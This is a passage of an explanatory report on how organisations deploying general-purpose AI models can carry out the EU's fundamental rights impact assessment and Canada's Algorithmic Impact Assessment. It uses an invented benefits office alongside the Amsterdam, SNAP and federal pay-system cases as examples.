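# Impact assessments by organisations that deploy general-purpose AI models

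## Who knows what when an organisation uses someone else's AI model?

In an impact assessment, an organisation records how it expects a system to affect people, and what it will do about the harms, before putting the system into use. Governments now require these assessments for some uses of artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), for automated decision systems. Both duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a public agency or a bank.

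Many deployers now buy products built on a general-purpose model, which is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The deployer did not train the model and usually cannot look inside it. It is an open question whether the deployer can still forecast the effects on people well enough for the assessment to be meaningful. That depends a good deal on who in the supply chain knows what.

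The idea of assessing impacts in advance comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required agencies to write environmental impact statements for engineering and construction projects and respond formally to every public comment. The results were mixed. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes how the statements came to justify projects instead of holding anyone to the predictions. Privacy law adopted the approach in the privacy impact assessment and the EU's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), while companies developed human rights impact assessments. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the EU's new duty to assess impacts on fundamental rights to both the privacy and the human rights assessments. For algorithms, Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group,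 proposed a version in 2018 that was openly based on the environmental model, as *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) recounts. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws the lesson from the environmental experience that who has to answer to whom matters more than what the form contains.

### One office and its two suppliers

A hypothetical city benefits office handles 40,000 applications a year and has bought an assistant from a software firm. For each application, the assistant summarises the applicant's papers, retrieves passages from the office's policy manual and drafts a suggested outcome, which a caseworker accepts or changes. The software firm pays another company to use its language model, sending each request over the internet and getting text back. The company that develops the model is the model provider, the software firm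 is the system provider, and the office is the deployer.

Arrangements like that of the invented office are ordinary. Nava, a US public benefit corporation, built a chatbot for caseworkers that takes its answers from pre-vetted sources, cites them, and connects to existing software. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study with employees of seven US cities, found that five had no capacity to develop AI themselves, so they would need a supplier.

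With a closed model, which its provider keeps on its own servers, the three parties typically see the following.

| | Model provider | Software firm (system provider) | Benefits office (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Holds it | A summary at most | A summary at most |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | Holds them | No access | No access |
| System instructions | Knows its own | Knows the ones it wrote | Only what the firm chooses or has agreed to show |
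| Retrieved documents | Only the passages that arrive with a request | Knows the collection and the search method | Owns the manual; sees the passages the assistant cites |
| Logs of requests and answers | Keeps what its terms allow | Usually keeps them | Gets what the contract provides |
| Affected people | No contact | No contact | Meets them and holds their files |

No party has all the information. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while organisations further down the supply chain know the use but often lack the technical skill. Cobbe and colleagues coined the term "accountability horizon" for this problem. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains it as the limited view that each party has beyond its own contractual partners. The benefits office, for example, has a contract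 with the software firm but may have none with the model provider, so it may have nobody there to ask.

The office does have black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, the training data or the internal workings. It has this access only to the finished assistant, so it cannot tell from a bad answer whether the model, the firm's instructions or the search through the manual caused it.

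System instructions are standing text that goes to the model ahead of every user's request. The model provider writes some, the software firm appends its own, and each generally sees only its own part. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of placing a demographic description in the system instructions ("You are talking to...") with that of placing it in the user's message ("I am..."), using six commercial models and 50 descriptions. In one task, the models ranked four cases by priority for a scarce resource, across 40 scenarios that included social services and healthcare. When the description was explicit, five of the six models moved further from their original rankings if it was in the system instructions than if it was in the user's message.

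Those models date from 2024, so the size of the effect does not show how large it would be in a current product. The researchers could write instructions through the providers' interfaces, but they had no access to the providers' underlying instructions, and neither would the software firm. Even full disclosure of those instructions would not establish how a model will behave, because models do not always follow their instructions. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) collects evidence of this.

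The city employees in *Legacy Procurement Practices* asked vendors about their AI systems, but vendors often refused to answer, citing intellectual property. They withheld weights and training data, and several also withheld accuracy figures broken down by demographic group. Cities had to sign a contract before they could access a system behind a vendor's paywall, which makes it difficult to forecast the system's effects before buying it. Some of the gap in knowledge was on the cities' side. In one chatbot purchase, the team never raised the risk of false answers with the vendor, and a privacy specialist whose department did obtain performance metrics could not say what value would count as good. The sample leans towards large cities, and employees of smaller ones were less likely to know of outside help.

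### Why a scoring formula is easier to forecast

Public agencies used algorithms on benefit applicants long before language models existed, and these older systems are a useful comparison. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a method that lets people see how each characteristic raises or lowers the score. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, which they tested on an invented applicant.

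The formula has 15 inputs, one number as its output and one purpose, so an analyst can run past applicants through it and count the wrongful flags in each group. The benefits office's assistant is harder to test this way. Its inputs are letters, payslips and medical notes, which may be in any language and badly organised. Its output is prose, which can reach the right outcome but cite the wrong rule, or state the rule correctly but leave out an exemption that applies, so someone first has to define what counts as an error.

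A general-purpose model also has no single intended use to test against. The provider prepares it for tasks as different as writing recipes and writing computer code, and the office's staff may use it in ways the software firm never planned, such as translating a decision letter.

The system also includes everything attached to the model, such as the policy manual and any tool the assistant can call, like an income database. Nava found, in both rounds of an early experiment with a benefits chatbot, that accuracy depended on how people prompted it, so caseworkers' phrasing habits are in effect part of the system too. Testing the parts separately and adding up the results is not enough. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) summarises work by Hopkins and colleagues, who argue that AI supply chains are not modular, because a design choice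 upstream can interact with choices downstream in ways that neither party sees.

The assistant may well be more accurate than a formula, but its mistakes are harder to list in advance.

### What the office has to predict

The office's forecast depends on how often the assistant errs, whom the errors affect, and how staff use its output and what procedures apply to it. Some arithmetic shows why these should be considered separately, though people tend to group them under "accuracy".

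Suppose the assistant gets 5% of its suggestions wrong. On 40,000 applications that is 2,000 wrong suggestions a year. If caseworkers let 70% of those through, 1,400 wrong decisions follow; if a second check catches most of them, perhaps 200 do. Now suppose that 4,000 of the applicants write in a second language, and that the assistant errs on 14% of their cases and 4% of everyone else's. That makes 560 errors plus 1,440, which is again 2,000, and again 5%. The headline figure is the same although one group faces three and a half times the risk. (Even the full set of numbers is a stand-in. Metcalf and colleagues, quoted in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023), point out that the "impacts" in an assessment are proxies for harms that are often quite different things. A wrong suggestion is one line in a log. The harm is a month without rent money.)

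Before it starts, the office knows least about **how often the assistant errs**. The error rate depends on a model the office cannot inspect and on the mix of cases the office receives. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) illustrate the work involved in measuring it in *LLMs in social services*. To test chatbot advice on the US food assistance programme SNAP, they built 770 multiple-choice questions and had two experts confirm each answer. Nava's chatbot scored 85% on all the questions used in their study, but between 76% and 82% on the 45-question sets that caseworkers took, so the choice of questions alone changed the score by several points. Small facts about a client matter too. For example, a senior on certain benefits can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a disability cannot.

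The office can partly answer **who bears the errors**. It knows who applies, which languages they use and who tends to struggle with the forms. It doesn't know the error rate for each group, and would have to measure this itself if the vendor refuses to supply it. Some agencies have neglected such checks even when they had the means to do them. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told reporters it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed it had never audited its own model for bias.

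**What staff and procedures do with the output** is where the office knows more than either supplier. It sets the caseload, the training, the second checks and the appeals process. But knowing more than the suppliers is a low bar, and the best experiment available suggests that intuition is a poor guide here. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations a 45-question test. A control group worked alone and scored 49%. The others saw suggestions that the researchers had fixed in advance to be right between 53% and 100% of the time. With the best suggestions, caseworkers gained 27 percentage points. With a wrong suggestion on an easy question, accuracy dropped from 75% to about 30%, so people abandoned answers they would probably have got right by themselves. (Only four easy questions went into that comparison, so the exact size of the drop is shaky. The direction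 was the same for medium and hard questions.)

Caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, effectively zero. Caseworkers reported following it about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not differ significantly with its quality. They also under-used it when it was right, since they scored only 65% on hard questions even when its suggestions were never wrong. These results cast doubt on plans to rely on a human to make the final decision, or to ask staff after a month whether the tool is any good.

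The questions were multiple-choice, and the participants advise clients rather than rule on applications, so a live office would differ. Behaviour also changes over time. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of the same kind of chatbot in Los Angeles. Still, the office is the only party in the chain that can run such a test on its own caseworkers, and it can do so without access to the model's weights.

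### When an assessment is meaningful

An assessment is meaningful if it could change the decision to deploy and if someone could later check its forecasts against what happened. A statement such as "The assistant will support fair and efficient decisions" meets neither condition. An assessment could meet both by predicting that fewer than 25 of 500 randomly sampled suggestions will misstate a rule, and by committing the organisation to switch the assistant off if more do. It would meet them even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

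Amsterdam's Smart Check is an example of a system that passed its tests. In the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could judge better than a staff member which applications deserved investigation. Tests supported both claims. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, but after the team reweighted the training data, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. In internal tests, Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

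Then the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model while staff reviewed the same files. The model flagged more people than before, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that warranted a closer look. It was also biased again, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. In November 2023 the responsible city official stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

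Amsterdam stopped the project because of the live comparison, which could count against it because the city had made claims specific enough to be proved wrong. The city had also completed a DPIA, a human rights assessment and several other reviews, but none of them stopped the project. Its council of benefits recipients and advocates had called for an end to the project in March 2022, on the ground that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but that did not stop it either. The decision to stop was not obviously right, because the city went back to a manual process that, by its own analysis, was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

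Amsterdam could read its formula, held the training data and had measured its own caseworkers for comparison, yet its forecast still got the direction of the bias wrong. This suggests that seeing inside a model helps less than one might hope. A trial on real applications, with staff working alongside, exposed the mistake. A benefits office with only black-box access could run such a trial too, provided its contract lets it start small and withdraw.

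## What does the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment ask deployers to predict?

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system, meaning one used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, and to send the result to a regulator. The article does not require a trial on live applications like the one that ended Amsterdam's Smart Check. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as non-discrimination, data protection and social assistance. A benefits office can write most of the assessment's six elements from what it already knows about its own work, but it will struggle with the element on specific risks of harm, because that depends on how the assistant behaves.

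### Which deployers must write one

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* places the duty on two groups. The first group is public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. They must carry out an assessment for every listed kind of high-risk system except those for critical infrastructure. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, mention education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide such services. The second group is anyone, public or private, who uses AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

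Most private employers do not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so a city that screens job applicants with AI must write one, but a supermarket chain using the same product is exempt. The duty also applies to banks that use AI to score borrowers, though not to car insurers that use it to set premiums.

The benefits office is a public body, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits is on the list. If the office is in an EU city, it must write a FRIA as long as the assistant counts as high-risk, and the software firm makes that judgement first. Article 6(3) of the Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider that relies on this exception must document its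 reasoning before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. If the firm decided that its assistant only prepares files, the office would receive a product without the high-risk label and would seem to have no duty to write a FRIA. But the firm would find that decision hard to justify, because the assistant suggests an outcome on every application.

### The six elements

| Element of Article 27(1) | What the deployer must describe | What the benefits office could write |
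|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Where the system fits into its work | A caseworker reads the assistant's summary, the rules it cites and its suggested outcome, then accepts or changes the suggestion |
| (b) Time and frequency | How long and how often it will use the system | Every application, about 160 each working day, for the length of the contract |
| (c) People | Which categories of people the use will probably affect | Applicants and their households, including 4,000 applicants who write in a second language |
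| (d) Risks | The specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has told it | Depends on what the assistant gets wrong, how often and for whom |
| (e) Oversight | How people will supervise the system, following the provider's instructions | The caseworker decides, and a supervisor rechecks a sample |
| (f) Response | What it will do if the harms occur, including internal governance and complaints | Appeals, back-payment, and a named official who can switch the assistant off |

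Element (e) requires deployers to describe their human oversight, but not to show that it works. Caseworkers in the SNAP experiment often followed bad suggestions, so an office could accurately report that its caseworkers have the final say and still be wrong about the effect.

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. Under that definition, element (d) requires the deployer to have some idea of how probable each harm is, as well as to list what could go wrong. Article 27 contains no method for estimating that probability.

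### Where the facts about risk come from

The deployer must take into account the information that the provider supplies under Article 13, which requires providers of high-risk systems to issue instructions for use. For the benefits office, the provider is the software firm. Article 13 does not require the company that developed the language model to give the office any information. What the firm knows about the model depends on a written agreement between the two companies, which Article 25(4) requires, and the office is not a party to it. Information about the model's weaknesses therefore has to reach the firm under that agreement and then be included in the firm's instructions, and the office can read only the instructions.

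The recitals in Mishcon de Reya's copy justify putting the duty on deployers anyway, on the grounds that deployers know the context and the people and so can spot risks that the provider did not foresee. This is true of some risks. The office knows that many of its applicants hold several short contracts at once, so it can work out that an assistant which misreads overlapping payslips would hurt them. But it can't work out from that knowledge whether the assistant actually misreads the payslips.

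Under the recitals, a deployer should consider all relevant information, "including but not limited to" the provider's instructions. That would include the office's own tests and another city's experience, but Article 27 does not require anyone to run a test. Consultation is likewise optional under the recitals, which suggest that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

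In similar cases, deployers can also rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the provider has carried out. This is sensible for the parts that don't vary, and a small town may have no realistic alternative. It is risky for element (d), though, because the software firm can describe how its assistant failed in its own tests but has never seen this office's applicants. The article also does not define what makes two cases similar. Two cities could use the same assistant with different policy manuals and different mixes of languages, and get quite different errors.

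The duty applies to the first use of the system. After that, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed or gone out of date. Relying on the deployer's judgement works for changes the office makes itself, such as extending the assistant to a new benefit, but less well for changes the model provider makes, because the office may not hear about them.

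After completing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems, and submits a filled-in template. It does not have to wait for permission. The amended Article 77 also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents through that authority when their work requires it. An equality body, for example, could ask to see what the benefits office wrote about second-language applicants.

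### A draft template and a later start

The Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft turns Article 27(1) into a questionnaire in the same order, so anything about the system's behaviour fits most naturally under element (d). An accompanying draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The guidance on the provider's obligations could help the benefits office most, because it could settle how much information an office can expect from the provider before it has to put its answers in writing.

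Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. Deployers that will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, the AI Office plans to balance the test group by sector, size and country. Deployers will have to use the final template, which will also become an online form. In the meantime, public authorities can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil society organisation ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide divides the work into five phases.

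The duty will apply from 2 December 2027. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026).

Some deployers may have even longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of systems already on the market before the start date only if the design changes significantly. Suppose the software firm first sold its assistant to another EU city in 2026. Under the recitals, the relevant date is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so a copy that the benefits office puts into service in 2028 would appear to fall within the grace period if the design has not changed significantly.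 The office would then have until 2 August 2030, when providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply in any case. A bank with an older credit-scoring system has no such deadline.

### How much the data protection assessment can cover

Many deployers will already have written a DPIA, which EU data protection law requires when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. The benefits office, which sends medical notes and payslips to two other companies, would almost certainly need one. Under the original Article 27(4), the FRIA should "complement" a DPIA that already met one of the obligations. The 2026 amendment allows a deployer to cross-reference the DPIA or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA, and requires the official template to leave room for both.

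The office can reuse the DPIA for some elements, because it already describes which documents the office processes, why, and who receives them. But the DPIA may not fully cover the risk element. A DPIA for the assistant might thoroughly examine whether applicants' medical notes could leak, without considering whether the assistant overlooks the exemption that those notes prove.

Alessandro Mantelero, the law professor whose work on the origins of the FRIA came up earlier, argues that this happens in practice in a May 2026 guidance note on the FRIA for the Commission's research directorate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that Mantelero accepts that a DPIA is already supposed to look beyond data protection. But he argues that real DPIAs give other rights limited attention, and that assessors justify their final decision in data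 protection categories, which obscures their reasoning about everything else. If he is right, deployers will be most tempted to use the new freedom to copy from the DPIA where it is weakest, in its treatment of rights other than data protection.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one 64-page document. After shared opening sections on the project and the AI system, about 40 pages cover data protection and five cover fundamental rights. The rights section is not necessarily shallow, and the people behind the Catalan method deliberately avoided long checklists. Still, the page counts suggest that an official completing the template will spend most of the time on data protection.

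The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) studied how organisations handle these risks by interviewing providers and deployers of AI systems, and AI experts, in several countries including Germany and Ireland. None of the interviewees was yet legally required to write a FRIA, and FRA finished the study before the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025. The agency called for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler rules, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". Interviews can show how people carry out an assessment and what they overlook, but not whether their forecasts were accurate.

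### What counts as "likely"

Article 27 has no method for rating a risk, so deployers will look for one elsewhere. Two published methods are available. Mantelero led the working group behind the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) model, which the authority presented in January 2025 after applying it to four real cases. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a May 2026 note for applicants to EU research programmes, sets out a similar approach but is explicitly not official EU guidance. Because Mantelero worked on both methods, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

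In the Catalan model, the assessor picks the rights that the system could affect and makes four judgements about each. The probability of harm and the exposure (how much of the affected population it could reach) combine into a likelihood. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it combine into a severity. Likelihood and severity together give the overall risk to that right. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates what remains. The May 2026 note relies on the same four considerations, with the levels low, medium, high and very high. It uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so a low risk to privacy can't offset a very high risk of discrimination.

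The ban on averaging is a strength, but the treatment of likelihood is weaker. Suppose again, in the invented benefits office example, that the assistant errs on 14% of second-language applications and 4% of the rest, and that caseworkers let 70% of the errors through. Then 392 second-language applicants get a wrong decision each year. They are about 1% of all applicants but nearly 10% of the second-language group, so the exposure rating depends on which population the assessor has in mind. The probability rating is also ambiguous, because it is practically certain that somebody will get a wrong decision, yet the chance for a randomly chosen applicant is 3.5%. An assessor who enters the small individual chance as the probability and the small share of applicants as the exposure counts the same fact twice and understates the risk.

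Without a test, the office would not have the 14% and 4% figures to discuss, but it could still complete the form. In October 2026 APDCAT released free software that leads an organisation through its model in six steps. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the program records which AI models a system uses, such as GPT-4, and exports a finished report. APDCAT states that the results depend on the organisation's own information and judgements. An organisation could enter "medium" after testing 500 applications or after a short meeting, and the calculation would be the same. The residual risk has the same weakness, since somebody has to judge how much a second check will help.

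The research note has one safeguard that the software lacks, a separate questionnaire for the ethics reviewers who examine funding applications. This means a second person reads the ratings and can ask where they came from. Under their checklist, reviewers should also request an assessment if a proposal has none. A city office filling in the Catalan program by itself has no second reader until its assessment reaches the regulator.

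There is a reasonable case for expressing the overall rating in words instead of numbers. Rights are not interchangeable quantities, and a made-up probability of 0.3 would look more scientific than "medium" without being better founded. Using words is no reason to leave out the evidence for the rating, though. An assessor could easily write "high, because 21 of 150 test applications in a second language got wrong results".

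### When the deployer becomes the provider

All of this assumes that the high-risk system has a provider whose instructions the office can read. Under Article 25(1) of the Act, the office can itself become the provider, for example by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A city therefore has reason to be cautious about relaunching a supplier's product under the city's brand.

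Point (c) of the same paragraph matters more for general-purpose AI. It covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the benefits office might subscribe to a general chat assistant instead of buying the specialised one, and tell its caseworkers to paste in applications and ask who qualifies. The chat assistant was not high-risk as sold, but this use makes it high-risk, so the office now counts as its provider.

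In Osborne Clarke's copy of the definitions, the intended purpose is the use that the original provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The wording of a brochure can therefore affect who counts as the provider. If the software firm markets its product for deciding benefit claims, the firm is the provider, but if it markets the product as a tool for summarising documents and the office uses it to assess eligibility, the office may well be the provider.

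A deployer that becomes a provider must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, and must be able to demonstrate this to an authority on request. Element (d) of the FRIA then becomes circular, because the deployer has to produce the information it is supposed to take into account.

Under Article 25(2), as revised by the 2026 amendments, the original company must cooperate with the new provider. Where relevant, this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the duty doesn't apply if the original company has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general chat assistant to millions of customers has a strong incentive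 to put this in its terms. If it does, the office would have a provider's full obligations but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

### The office's risk element, with its blanks

In the ordinary case, the office has bought the specialised assistant, and the software firm is the provider. Suppose the firm's instructions for use give a single overall accuracy figure. The office's draft of element (d) might look like this.

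| Risk of harm | What the office can write | **Blank** | Who could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible person is refused because the assistant misstated a rule or missed an exemption | A refusal can mean a month without rent money; an appeal can reverse it, but slowly | How often this happens on the office's own applications | The office, by testing |
| Errors fall more heavily on people who write in a second language | 4,000 applicants a year, and which languages they use | The error rate for each language | The office by testing, or the firm if it has the figures |
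| Caseworkers accept wrong suggestions | Caseload, training and second checks | The share of wrong suggestions that get through | The office, by testing its own staff |
| The assistant retrieves records that the case does not require | Which databases the office agreed to connect | What the assistant can actually reach, and with whose permissions | The firm, with the office's IT staff |
| The assistant's behaviour changes after a model update | The contract's terms on updates, if it has any | When the model will change, and what will be different | The model provider, in part |
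| An applicant cannot contest a refusal because the written reasons are not what led to it | The appeals procedure | Whether the assistant's stated reasons match what produced its suggestion | Possibly nobody |

The blank about retrieval may surprise an office that thinks the risk lies in the model. In *The FRIA is coming*, Kumar describes months of conversations with privacy, security and compliance teams, who could usually name the model, the vendor, the purpose and the applicable law, but were much less certain what the system could access once somebody had connected it to internal systems. This is one practitioner's impression and isn't based on a count, but it fits the benefits office, where a badly set permission could let the assistant bring one applicant's medical history into another's file.

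The office can fill in three of the six blanks without help from the model provider, using only test cases and staff time. But to find out whether the assistant treats disabled applicants or ethnic minorities worse, the office has to know who belongs to those groups, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act previously gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, extends that basis to deployers in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

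The office still has to decide what to write in the spaces it cannot fill by its deadline, and Article 27 has no rule for this. It could complete the form by writing "medium", but writing "unknown, and we will measure it on 500 applications before wider use" would commit the office to finding out and give the regulator something to check a few months later.

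## How does Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment treat what a department does not know?

Unlike Article 27, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) has a rule for unknown answers. Federal departments are officially instructed to choose the option with the lowest score when they cannot answer a question. On the risk questions, a higher score means more risk, so a department that knows little about a system can get a lower score than one that knows the system's faults. The score determines which safeguards apply, including whether an outside expert must review the system.

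### Which systems need an AIA

The duty comes from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central office that sets administrative rules for federal departments. The directive took effect in 2019 and covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system is covered even if a caseworker signs every decision. A federal department that used an assistant like the invented benefits office's would therefore need an AIA. The office belongs to a city and has no such duty, but it could still complete the form because the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* web tool is open source and free for anyone to use.

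*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the government extended the directive to internal services in 2023, so that it covered tools that help to decide federal employees' pay. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive does not cover AI that plays no part in administrative decisions, although rules on privacy and security still apply. The directive also exempts systems in test environments.

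Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what they built. They publish the second version on the government's open data portal, in English and French. After that they review it on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. These instructions are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, which also explains the scoring.

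### How the score works

The form has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the service reaches disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed and configured the system |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it is a trade secret or hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision the system supports |
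| Impact | 20 | 52 | How long the effects last and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information |

The Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The weights therefore reflect policy judgement rather than data on which systems went wrong.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, or what the department does to manage the risks. The department subtracts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of those points, or 62. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels. The requirements below come from the April 2023 version of the directive.

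| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least two experts | A person | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

Level II also requires the department to tell clients in plain language that it uses the system, and to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for examining how a policy affects people differently by gender and other characteristics. The department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert. Level I requires neither publication nor expert consultation, so the line between Levels I and II matters most for outside scrutiny.

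Mitigation can move a project across that line. A project with 48 risk points scores 28%, which is Level II. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 40.8 points, or 24%, and the project no longer needs a peer review. During the design phase, many mitigation questions are about plans ("Will you..."), so a department can earn points for measures it has only promised to take. It has to answer again before production, when those measures should be in place.

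### When the answer is unknown

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wants departments to answer each question "so that the impact score can be accurate", but in the next sentence it tells them to select the lowest-scoring option when the answer is unknown. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* already contained this rule in May 2024, when the form was shorter, with 51 risk questions and 126 points. The web tool treated missing answers the same way, showing Level 1 and a score of zero for a blank form in March 2025.

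A department could score 41 points elsewhere on the current form and know nothing about the algorithm. If the lowest options in the algorithm part are worth zero, as they were in the earlier form, its total would stay at 41 out of 169, or 24%. That is Level I, which doesn't require anyone outside the department to review the system. The same system could score 56, or 33%, which is Level II, if the department gave the worst possible answers to the algorithm questions.

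The rule can matter at higher levels too. A project with 80 points from other questions scores 47%, which allows the system to decide by itself. The worst answers to the algorithm questions would raise the score to 56%, and a person would then have to make the final decision.

These are extreme cases, because someone who buys a language model can answer some of the algorithm questions without access to the model. The benefits office knows that its assistant uses a closed model and that the model is hard to explain, so it should accept the points for both. It knows much less about the training data, which the form covers in a section worth 55 points.

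The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the revised questionnaire. One question is whether the training and testing data represent the people the department serves, and another is whether biases in the training data could make discrimination more likely. Departments can answer "Unsure" to both and explain why. This is an improvement, because "Unsure" is often the only truthful answer for an office that bought its model.

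But it fits badly with the general instruction. If "Unsure" scores higher than "No", a department that follows the instruction has to answer that the training data contain no such biases. The department must then explain on the form how it confirmed this, which it cannot do. The questionnaire's text gives no point values, so an official cannot tell from it whether answering "Unsure" raises the score.

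The same rule is cautious on the mitigation questions, where the lowest option earns no credit. A department that does not know whether its records will show which version of the system it used therefore gets no credit for those records. The Secretariat could make the whole form cautious with a small wording change that tells departments to choose the answer least favourable to the project.

The Secretariat gives no reason for the current rule. A plausible one is that many minor projects would be rated Level III if a department gave every open question the worst possible score at the start of the design phase, when it may not have chosen a supplier. Completing the form a second time should replace guesses about the department's own plans with facts. But it does not help with facts that a model provider withholds, because the department will know no more about those at launch than it did at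 the start.

### The pay-backlog assistant

A federal project shows how a department completes the form in practice. The federal pay system, Phoenix, has caused pay problems for years, and the news outlet CKOM reported that the government has spent at least $3.5 billion on it since 2017. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which handles federal pay, built a prototype assistant for the compensation agents who correct the errors. It started with "acting" cases, in which an employee temporarily fills a higher-paid position, and only with cases more than a year old.

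The assistant compares an employee's account data with collective agreements, directives and job aids, and writes a summary with advice for the agent. It might point out that the salary on file does not match the collective agreement. The agent decides what to do. The invented benefits office uses its assistant in much the same way, with a policy manual in place of the collective agreements.

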